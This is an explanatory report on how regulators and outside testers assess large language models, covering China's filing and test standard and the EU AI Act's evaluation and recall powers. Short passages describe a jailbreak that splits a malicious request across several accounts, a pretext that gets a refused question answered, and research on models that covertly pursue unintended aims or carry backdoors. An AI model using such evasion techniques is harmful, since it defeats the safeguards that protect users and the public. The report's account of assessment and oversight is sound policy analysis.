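# Security assessment of large language models by regulators and independent testers

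## What a security assessment is and who can carry it out

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers, essays, computer code and, increasingly, instructions that other software carries out. A security assessment is a structured check of whether the model and its safeguards meet stated requirements on misuse, harmful output, dangerous capability and resistance to attack. The companies that build the models, called developers, have long done most of this checking themselves, which is known as self-assessment. An independent assessment is done by a regulator, government institute or outside firm that the developer does not control. China, the European Union, the United States and Britain now all have some arrangement for independent assessment.

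*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of the most capable ("frontier") models, estimates that the specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes that do outside testing employ only a few hundred people full time. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), notes that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, though each can involve different work.

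### What an assessor looks for

The most familiar kind of finding is harmful output, such as a chatbot giving a tester a private individual's home address. Countries disagree about what else counts as harmful. A Chinese standard for generative AI, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated into English, covers more than 30 risks. These include leaks of personal information, which almost anyone would list, but the standard also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, which many people would not include.

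A safeguard fails when the model does something its developer meant it to refuse, and a technique that gets past a safeguard is called a "jailbreak". For example, if a model refuses to write a program that steals passwords, a tester might split the job into a dozen harmless-looking requests, send them from several accounts and assemble the program from the answers. Academic researchers demonstrated this technique before anyone found it in real misuse, according to Brundage and colleagues.

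A dangerous capability is something the model can do that would help somebody cause serious harm, whether or not the finished product allows it. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives the example of questions about laboratory procedures that experts regard as the bottleneck in making a biological weapon. A model that answers them well has the capability. A refusal does not show whether the model could have answered, so testers sometimes ask for a version with most of the safeguards left out.

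A security assessment can also cover the protection of the model itself. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. An assessor who discovers that an ordinary staff account can download them has found a serious weakness without querying the model. Ordinary corporate security testing is a mature business, and developers buy it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders have looked much less at the protection of weights and at other forms of attack specific to machine learning.

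### Safety, security and *anquan*

Engineers traditionally distinguish safety from security. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk of harm, typically from faults, design errors or accidents. Security is protection against anyone who means to do damage. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), takes a rule of thumb from the British and American specialists Bloomfield and Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

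This division is hard to apply to language models. When a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, the involvement of an adversary suggests a security problem, but the harm to outsiders suggests a safety problem. Brundage and colleagues class misuse as a safety problem and reserve "security" for the protection of the model, its infrastructure and its users' data. The British government instead treats misuse as a security problem. It announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a mission centred on national security and criminal misuse.

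Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the names of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law and, as Zhao shows, in the standard term for the "functional safety" of cars and industrial equipment. Translators have to choose between the two meanings: the translator of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* mostly used "security", while CSET's introduction to the later generative AI standard uses "safety risks". Zhao would like engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and adopt another word, *anbao*, for security, without renaming existing laws. Because *anquan* still has both meanings, a single *anquan* assessment can naturally include political content, privacy and hacking.

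An assessor therefore can't rely on a law's label to know what to examine. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models with those covered by two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three fully cover information security. The European code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the state laws cover only in part. The code partly covers harms from people's interactions with chatbots, such as emotional dependence, which the state laws don't cover.

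### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. Outsiders could respond in four ways.

An evaluation measures what the model does or can do. The evaluator runs a set of test requests on the model and gets a number or a description, in this case a refusal rate. The evaluation does not establish whether a rate of 99 per cent is good enough.

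In verification, the verifier checks a developer's figure against the evidence behind it and reports whether the figure is true. This may involve rerunning the tests with the same prompts and scoring rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, doing so often reveals coding errors, or results that shift when the wording changes slightly. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines verification as confirming the truth of claims about past events or existing results. It uses "validation" for claims about an intended future use, where the checker confirms only that the claim is plausible. A verifier can therefore confirm that a model refused 99 per cent of a given set of requests, but not that it will be safe in the hands of the public.

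An audit checks an organisation's practices, records and claims against a standard or law. The auditor reviews policies, logs, meeting minutes and perhaps test results, interviews staff, and reports how far the organisation meets the requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit starts. In the example, the auditor might ask whether the company's own policy sets a minimum refusal rate, and whether the executives who approved the release had seen the figure. An audit need not include testing the model. The term is used loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), for example, treats AI audits as a kind of structured evaluation, and by that definition much ordinary outside testing would be an audit.

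Certification uses the results of such work and a published standard to produce a formal statement that the product, process or organisation conforms to that standard. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a third party must issue the statement. A developer that issues one about its own model is making a "declaration". The certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. A company certified against ISO/IEC 27001, the well-known standard for managing information security, could still have a chatbot that gives out instructions for making explosives, because the standard does not cover that. The standards are the weak point in certifying AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that they are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems, or the people checking them, should meet.

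### The assessors, by distance from the developer

Bogen suggests judging independence by whether the developer decides which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings others can read. Funding and the choice of assessor also matter. The possible assessors differ on all of these points, roughly as follows.

| Assessor | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
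|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer, which decides what to publish |
| A firm the developer hires | The developer | The developer, or charitable donors | The developer, and others as far as the contract allows |
| A firm the developer must hire by law | Usually the developer, within legal limits | Usually the developer | The developer and whoever the law names |
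| A government institute working by agreement | Institute and developer together, since either can decline | Taxpayers | Both of them; the public sees what they release |
| A regulator with legal powers | Lawmakers, who give the regulator the job | Taxpayers, though the company bears its own costs of complying | The regulator, which can act on it |

The developer's own staff know the system best and can examine any part of it. But they work for a company that wants to release a product, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve the system early.

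*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes outside firms and non-profits including METR, which measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend; and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Some of this work tests a developer's claims. METR, for instance, has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But developers also bring in outsiders just to fill gaps in expertise or staffing, which is closer to contract labour. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, work by an external body that acts for the developer and under its control still counts as the developer's own. The contracts are usually confidential, so readers of the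 published results often cannot tell how much control the developer had. Sometimes the developer does not name the firm.

A law that requires developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois's does, means they can no longer go without an outside assessor, but it does not necessarily change who pays. In financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Insurers could pay the auditors of AI companies instead, or a regulator could run a common fund, perhaps from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these options, because there is little evidence on which works.

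Government institutes avoid the problem of fees, but they still need developers' permission to test. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests through voluntary agreements. The two institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release. An institute can bring knowledge of classified subjects that a company may lack, but its work also reflects its government's priorities. In 2025, CAISI's mandate shifted towards national security, including the search for hidden "backdoors" in rival states' AI systems.

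A regulator does not need the developer's consent to assess a model. In China, a provider must submit a generative AI service to the authorities before offering it to the public, a procedure known as filing, and the European Union has given itself the power to evaluate a model directly. ISO/IEC classes regulators as "second parties", which have an interest in the product on behalf of its users, rather than as third parties. Regulators are still independent, in that the developer has no authority over them. ISO/IEC treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias and conflicts of interest, as a separate property, and an assessor can have one without the other. An independent firm that hopes for a repeat contract is not impartial, and the same may be true of a regulator whose government wants its national AI company to succeed.

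### Authorising a person, a laboratory and an instrument

A hospital blood test depends on a trained technician, a competent laboratory and an accurate analyser. Approving one of these gives little assurance about the others, and the same is true of language model tests.

Individual assessors are usually recognised through professional certification and registration. Registration means being entered on an official list. It may be required to practise, but it shows competence only if the body that keeps the list checks for it. Under the scheme the UK government is considering, an authority would compare an applicant's skills and experience with a professional standard. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, registers audit firms and then inspects them.

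Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a defined task. In Britain that body is UKAS, which has been accrediting firms to certify AI management systems against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance and TÜV UK were among the first, with 12 more applicants behind them. UKAS examines the certifier, and the certifier examines how a company manages its AI, but neither has to test a model. Designation is a public authority's decision to name a body as qualified for a role set out in law, and the authority may require accreditation first.

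The instrument is whatever does the measuring, which can be a bank of questions, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), test software, the hardware it runs on, or a judge model, which grades another model's answers. Even a well-qualified tester in an accredited laboratory will get wrong results from a bad instrument. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a quiz about pathogens, which might measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The British plans come closest to approving instruments when they discuss certifying assurance processes, such as bias audits, but the UK government thinks the market is too immature for such certification. The same document cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

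### Coverage and trust

Whether independent assessment covers more than developers' own tests is a separate question from whether it deserves more trust. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives reasons to hope that the answer to both is yes, because outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. They can also compare one company with another, which no developer's staff can easily do.

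The developer, though, can examine much more of the model than most outside evaluators can. Brundage and colleagues found that most outsiders can only type in questions and read the replies, and they rarely have more than a few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but the difference in access is real. How much to trust an assessment depends on what the assessor stood to lose by reporting bad news and whether anyone could have stopped the report. An outsider might therefore be more credible than the developer on the few things it could examine, but have nothing to offer on the rest.

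## How China checks a model before public release

In China the developer of a public chatbot first assesses it against a national standard and sends the results to the authorities. Officials then log in and test the chatbot themselves, and they can keep it off the market until its answers satisfy them. The standard is public, but officials don't publish their own tests, and most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from lawyers who have taken companies through the process.

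### Which services have to file

The legal basis for China's checks is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other central regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses a model only for its own staff, or to a university that trains one purely for research.

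Article 17 limits the duty to file to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators read this phrase broadly. Rules from 2018 on internet services used much the same words. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, reports that those rules in practice covered virtually every product that lets people exchange information online. For generative AI, the duty generally extends to any chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Industry insiders added that officials sometimes included products meant only for businesses.

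Companies deal with three procedures, depending on what they offer. The oldest is algorithm filing, which dates from March 2022. Regulators created it for algorithms that choose what people see. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, gives news feeds, short videos, search ranking and online shopping as examples. The provider submits its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment no later than ten working days after launch. According to Bit Wise, this is largely a formality.

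Model filing is much harder than algorithm filing and has a weaker legal basis. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch, but the final text refers only to assessment under "relevant" state provisions and to algorithm filing. The CAC nevertheless set up an additional procedure for public generative services, in which officials test the model directly. Chinese lawyers call the combination of algorithm and model filing "dual filing". In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a product that combines a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The company files the search and ranking algorithms with the national CAC, and the generative model with the provincial office. According to Bit Wise, the generative model usually also goes through algorithm filing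 first.

Registration is for companies that build on a model somebody has already filed. For example, if a travel agency's website chatbot passes every question to another company's filed model, the agency registers the chatbot with the local CAC office and does not have to file the model again.

China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications on 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filing also sped up during 2026. Providers completed 48 filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September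 and October.

Foreign companies have to file too. In July 2026 the CAC announced the filing of seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, an AI digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC reviews products more cautiously when they depend on overseas software or servers, which lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that China requires.

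### From application to filing number

The provider first assesses its own model and prepares the paperwork. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a security self-assessment report, the service agreement, the rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. Zhong Lun wrote that the self-assessment reports developers were preparing in 2023 normally ran to over a hundred pages. The 2024 version of the assessment standard, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), required three people to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment as a whole, and the manager responsible for its legal part.

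The provider then creates test accounts for the provincial CAC office. The testers question the model, and if the answers are unacceptable, the provider fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) and the testers try again. This can take several rounds. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about the role of the provincial offices. Some said that these offices run their own tests, while others said that they only forward the documents to the national CAC. Practice may differ between provinces. The sources also disagreed about whether a company applies on its own initiative or waits for the CAC to ask.

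By February 2026, Beijing's internet office had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing then had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Zhong Lun found that the authorities could generally review the older security assessment for internet services within a month.

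Once the CAC accepts a filing, it adds the service to a public list. The provider has to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Officials stay in touch with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. The provider is also supposed to repeat its own assessment after every "important" update, but Bit Wise found little in the draft standard to explain which updates count. This ambiguity matters for companies that revise their models every few weeks.

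### What refusal means

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company whose model does not pass adjusts it and applies again, though some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside government can work out a failure rate. The Chinese technology news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned to offer them to the public, so a missing filing does not imply a rejection.

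Scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many AI firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Sheehan's view fits the evidence better, because a company that has to keep changing its product until officials accept it needs their permission, whatever the procedure is officially called.

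The CAC may also take down services that skip the procedure, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content, according to Yin and colleagues. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against abuses of AI, whose targets included models without the required filing or registration. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree, but that total also includes products with weak content filters or missing labels on AI-generated material. During the campaign Huawei added a check for filings to its app store review, which makes it harder for unfiled services to reach phone users.

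### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Providers assess their own models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of it. The first main version, TC260-003, was a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. The "T" in "GB/T" marks the current version as a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so providers that want their filing or registration accepted have good reason to follow it.

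The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups, and the provider needs a minimum number of test questions for every risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
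| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content falls under any risk in the first four groups, the provider may not use the source. It repeats the check on the data it has collected, then filters all of it before training. The provider must also keep licences, contracts and collection records, and get people's consent before training on their personal information. The standard requires a "reasonable" proportion of foreign to Chinese data but gives no figure.

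The provider writes its own questions to test the finished model. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, in every language and medium the service supports. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Human reviewers judge the answers to one random sample of questions, and software judges the answers to another.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. One contains questions it must refuse, all from the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it must *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A developer therefore can't pass by having the model change the subject whenever Chinese politics comes up, and a politically unacceptable answer can count against the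 model in the main test.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the main bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
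| Answers to the main bank, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The pass marks apply to each sample as a whole, so a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. The provider is supposed to update the question banks at least monthly. It also keeps a filter list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

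Much of the assessment is more like an audit than an evaluation. For example, the assessor reads the rules for data labellers, confirms that different people write and check the labels, and interviews the intellectual property manager to see whether they understand the job.

The national standard keeps almost all of the numbers from 2024, but it moves the question banks and refusal rates from the main text, where TC260-003 had them, to an appendix marked "for reference". The only pass mark for the model's output that also appears in the main text is the 90 per cent one. Providers now sample 4,000 items of each type of training data, rather than 4,000 in all. The standard also adds requirements for models that run on phones and other devices, and for regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

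TC260 also dropped two passages of the 2024 document from the draft national standard in May 2024, as Bit Wise reported in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. The first required providers who built on another company's model to use one that the authorities had on file. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some lawyers thought a company could still get through if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough. The second passage covered long-term dangers and included no tests, but under it providers were to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons.

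### What officials test for themselves

TC260-003 allowed a provider to hire an outside agency for the assessment, but industry insiders cited by Bit Wise said virtually no provider had done so by 2024. The provider therefore usually writes the questions, runs the tests, judges the answers and reports the score. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, known as L-Squared, has argued that companies may train on forbidden data and hide this from regulators. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on the origin of data are hard to enforce. CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given the industry's fierce competition and rapid release of new models.

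Officials who test the model through an account can read its answers themselves instead of relying on the provider's score. But they can't see the training data through a chat window, so they still depend largely on the provider's records to assess it.

Bit Wise found no official information on what the tests contain. All the insiders interviewed expected them to focus mainly on whether the model's content was acceptable. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, which they could not name. The most specific evidence comes from NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase reported that provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires, and it advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions rather than 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent rather than 95. NetEase gains if its customers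 think the process is difficult, but one of its subsidiaries helped to draft the national standard, so it is well placed to know. All these accounts date from 2024, and the lawyers stressed that the procedure kept changing.

Officials have not published their questions, sample sizes, pass marks or results for individual models. Keeping at least the questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train its model on them. Still, a user who sees a filing number knows only that officials accepted the service, and cannot find out what they tested or how close the model came to being rejected.

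### State-linked testing bodies

The agencies that test for the CAC may be unknown, but the list of 41 organisations that drafted the national standard shows where the government has expertise. The first two are the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. The list also includes a state centre for cybersecurity review and certification and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax are on it too, so some of the largest developers helped to write the assessment that their own models undergo. Companies often help to write technical standards, and they know the technology, but they also have an interest in requirements that they can meet.

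The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own security assessment for new internet services in the telecommunications sector. Unlike the CAC's, it has a well-established procedure and recognised assessment institutions, according to Zhong Lun. Its content overlaps heavily with what the CAC asked of generative AI developers in 2023, and Zhong Lun could not tell how the two regulators would divide the work.

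The ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs Fangsheng, a benchmark platform for large models. It measures general ability and performance in particular industries as well as safety, so its results are useful for comparing products. Fangsheng doesn't seem to have a formal role in filing, since CAICT is not among the standard's 41 drafters and Bit Wise doesn't list a Fangsheng score among the attachments.

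State benchmarks may become more important. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities began work in July 2026 on a safety benchmark for AI models that addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If the CAC made the benchmark part of filing, developers would have to publish or submit results on questions they had not written themselves.

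### Censorship and other harms

Critics usually say that the Chinese system mainly serves censorship. Bit Wise calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard, and some of the standard's details support this. The keyword list only has to cover the first two groups of risks, with at least 200 words for each violation of socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that a model must refuse come from the same two groups. CSET reached a similar conclusion about a draft companion standard on training data, which it translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The draft defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China, as well as protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation.

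However, 23 of the 31 risks lie outside the first group, which concerns socialist core values. That group also includes terrorism and pornography, which many governments restrict. A provider that wrote only the minimum number of questions for each risk would have 450 on discrimination, 400 on socialist core values and 280 on everything else. Some of the standard's other provisions would be familiar in Europe. For instance, providers must give users a convenient way to stop what they type from being used for training, which should take no more than four clicks.

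Since 15 July 2026, new rules have barred providers of AI that imitates a human companion from designing it to control users psychologically or make them dependent on it. The rules also give special protection to children and old people. According to Yin and colleagues, companion services must undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. The CAC's notice for September and October lists the filing of one such service.

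The standard has much less on dangerous capabilities and resistance to attack. Bit Wise points out that the standard's tests consist of single questions and answers. Nobody has to try to jailbreak the model, so a chatbot could refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests, answer it when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation, and still pass. Commercial Chinese chatbots are harder to fool than that, partly because many close the conversation after a refusal. A separate Chinese standard deals with attacks on machine learning systems, and the current version of GB/T 45654 also tells providers to monitor user input for attacks. But a model can meet every pass mark without anyone measuring whether it could break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon. Officials might test for this privately, though none of the insiders Bit Wise interviewed suggested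 it was a priority.

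## How the European Union can evaluate a model itself

In the European Union, a developer can release a language model without asking officials to test it first. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, step in when it has doubts about a model. The Commission can demand documents, test the model with as much access as the developer's own staff have, and ask the developer to withdraw it. It can fine developers that refuse. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had sent developers several sets of questions, but no evaluation of a model had become public.

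### Models and the systems built on them

The act has separate rules for models and for the products made from them. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Large language models are the main example. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The finished products are called AI systems, and national authorities supervise most of them. Only "high-risk" systems, which have certain sensitive uses, need a formal assessment before they go on sale.

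Suppose a company licenses a language model and builds three products with it. The first ranks job applicants, the second guesses callers' emotions from their voices, and the third is a medical device that helps doctors read scans. All three are likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, but the company can assess the recruitment tool itself. The emotion detector may need to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The medical device follows the assessment procedure in EU medical device law, and that procedure will also have to cover the AI Act's requirements.

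| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has applied the relevant European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the rules for that product require |

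Article 43 of the act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, sets out the choice for biometric systems. If there are no "harmonised" standards (European technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised) and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, the provider has to use a notified body. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place when the system is for the police, or for immigration or asylum authorities.

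In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the act and signs a declaration that the system complies. A national authority can investigate later, but nobody outside the company has to look at the system before it goes on sale.

Standards and national authorities have been slow to arrive, so the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus also clarified that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't automatically require assessment by a notified body. If the law on that product lets manufacturers assess their own products, they still can, provided they apply standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

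The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role, and the office now supervises most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model. Where the act requires an outside assessment of such a system, the office is responsible for it but must delegate the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays it directly. These assessments will mostly concern biometric systems, because the office's remit excludes AI in regulated products.

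The AI Office can also inspect the companies whose systems it supervises, by entering their premises in the EU, copying records and questioning staff. The act's articles on models contain no similar power of entry, so the office may have more ways to investigate a company's chatbot than the model it runs on.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can designate others, based on criteria such as their capabilities, their number of users and the tools they can operate.

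Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The article does not require the provider to have outsiders do any of the testing. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The basic legal duty is therefore self-assessment, and outsiders become involved through the Commission's powers and a voluntary code of practice.

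### From a request for documents to a recall

In a statement on its new powers, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and will use formal powers where these are not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is usually to request, under Article 91, the documents that the provider has to keep or anything else needed to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether providers are meeting their duties. The weakness is that the provider supplies the information, so a company that ran poor tests can comply by handing over accurate records of them.

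The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as amended, lets the AI Office run its own tests on two grounds. It can test any general-purpose model if the documents were insufficient to show whether the provider complies with the act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is in the systemic-risk group. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

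The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt an investigation by sending a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group but hasn't been placed there. Lawfare describes the alert as one of two triggers for an evaluation, but the wording of Article 92 is looser. The AI Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, which suggests that it can also do so without one.

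Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the provider to take steps to comply with the act, take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated" concern. The article doesn't attach this condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The provider can also offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

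The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request made under Article 93. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or for giving misleading information. For any of these fines, it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

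A developer might report that its new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and the scientific panel might then receive evidence that it does. The panel would alert the AI Office, which would ask for the developer's test results. If these didn't settle the question, the office would consult the AI Board, obtain access to the model and have biologists test it. If the biologists confirmed the problem, the Commission could ask for stronger safeguards, or for the model's withdrawal until the developer has them, but the public could have been using the model throughout this process.

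In urgent cases, the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

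The Omnibus did not change Articles 90 to 93 or Article 101. These articles took effect on the act's general start date, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives as 2 August 2026. Providers' duties therefore applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
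| 2 August 2026 | Alerts (Article 90), requests for information (91), evaluations (92), measures (93) and fines (101) |
| 10 August 2026 | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for biometric systems and other high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

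### The Commission's access and its experts

The act mentions access to source code and access through an API (a programming interface that lets the tester's software send requests to the model). Under the procedural rules, the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

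The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions secret. Chinese officials, by contrast, test through ordinary user accounts.

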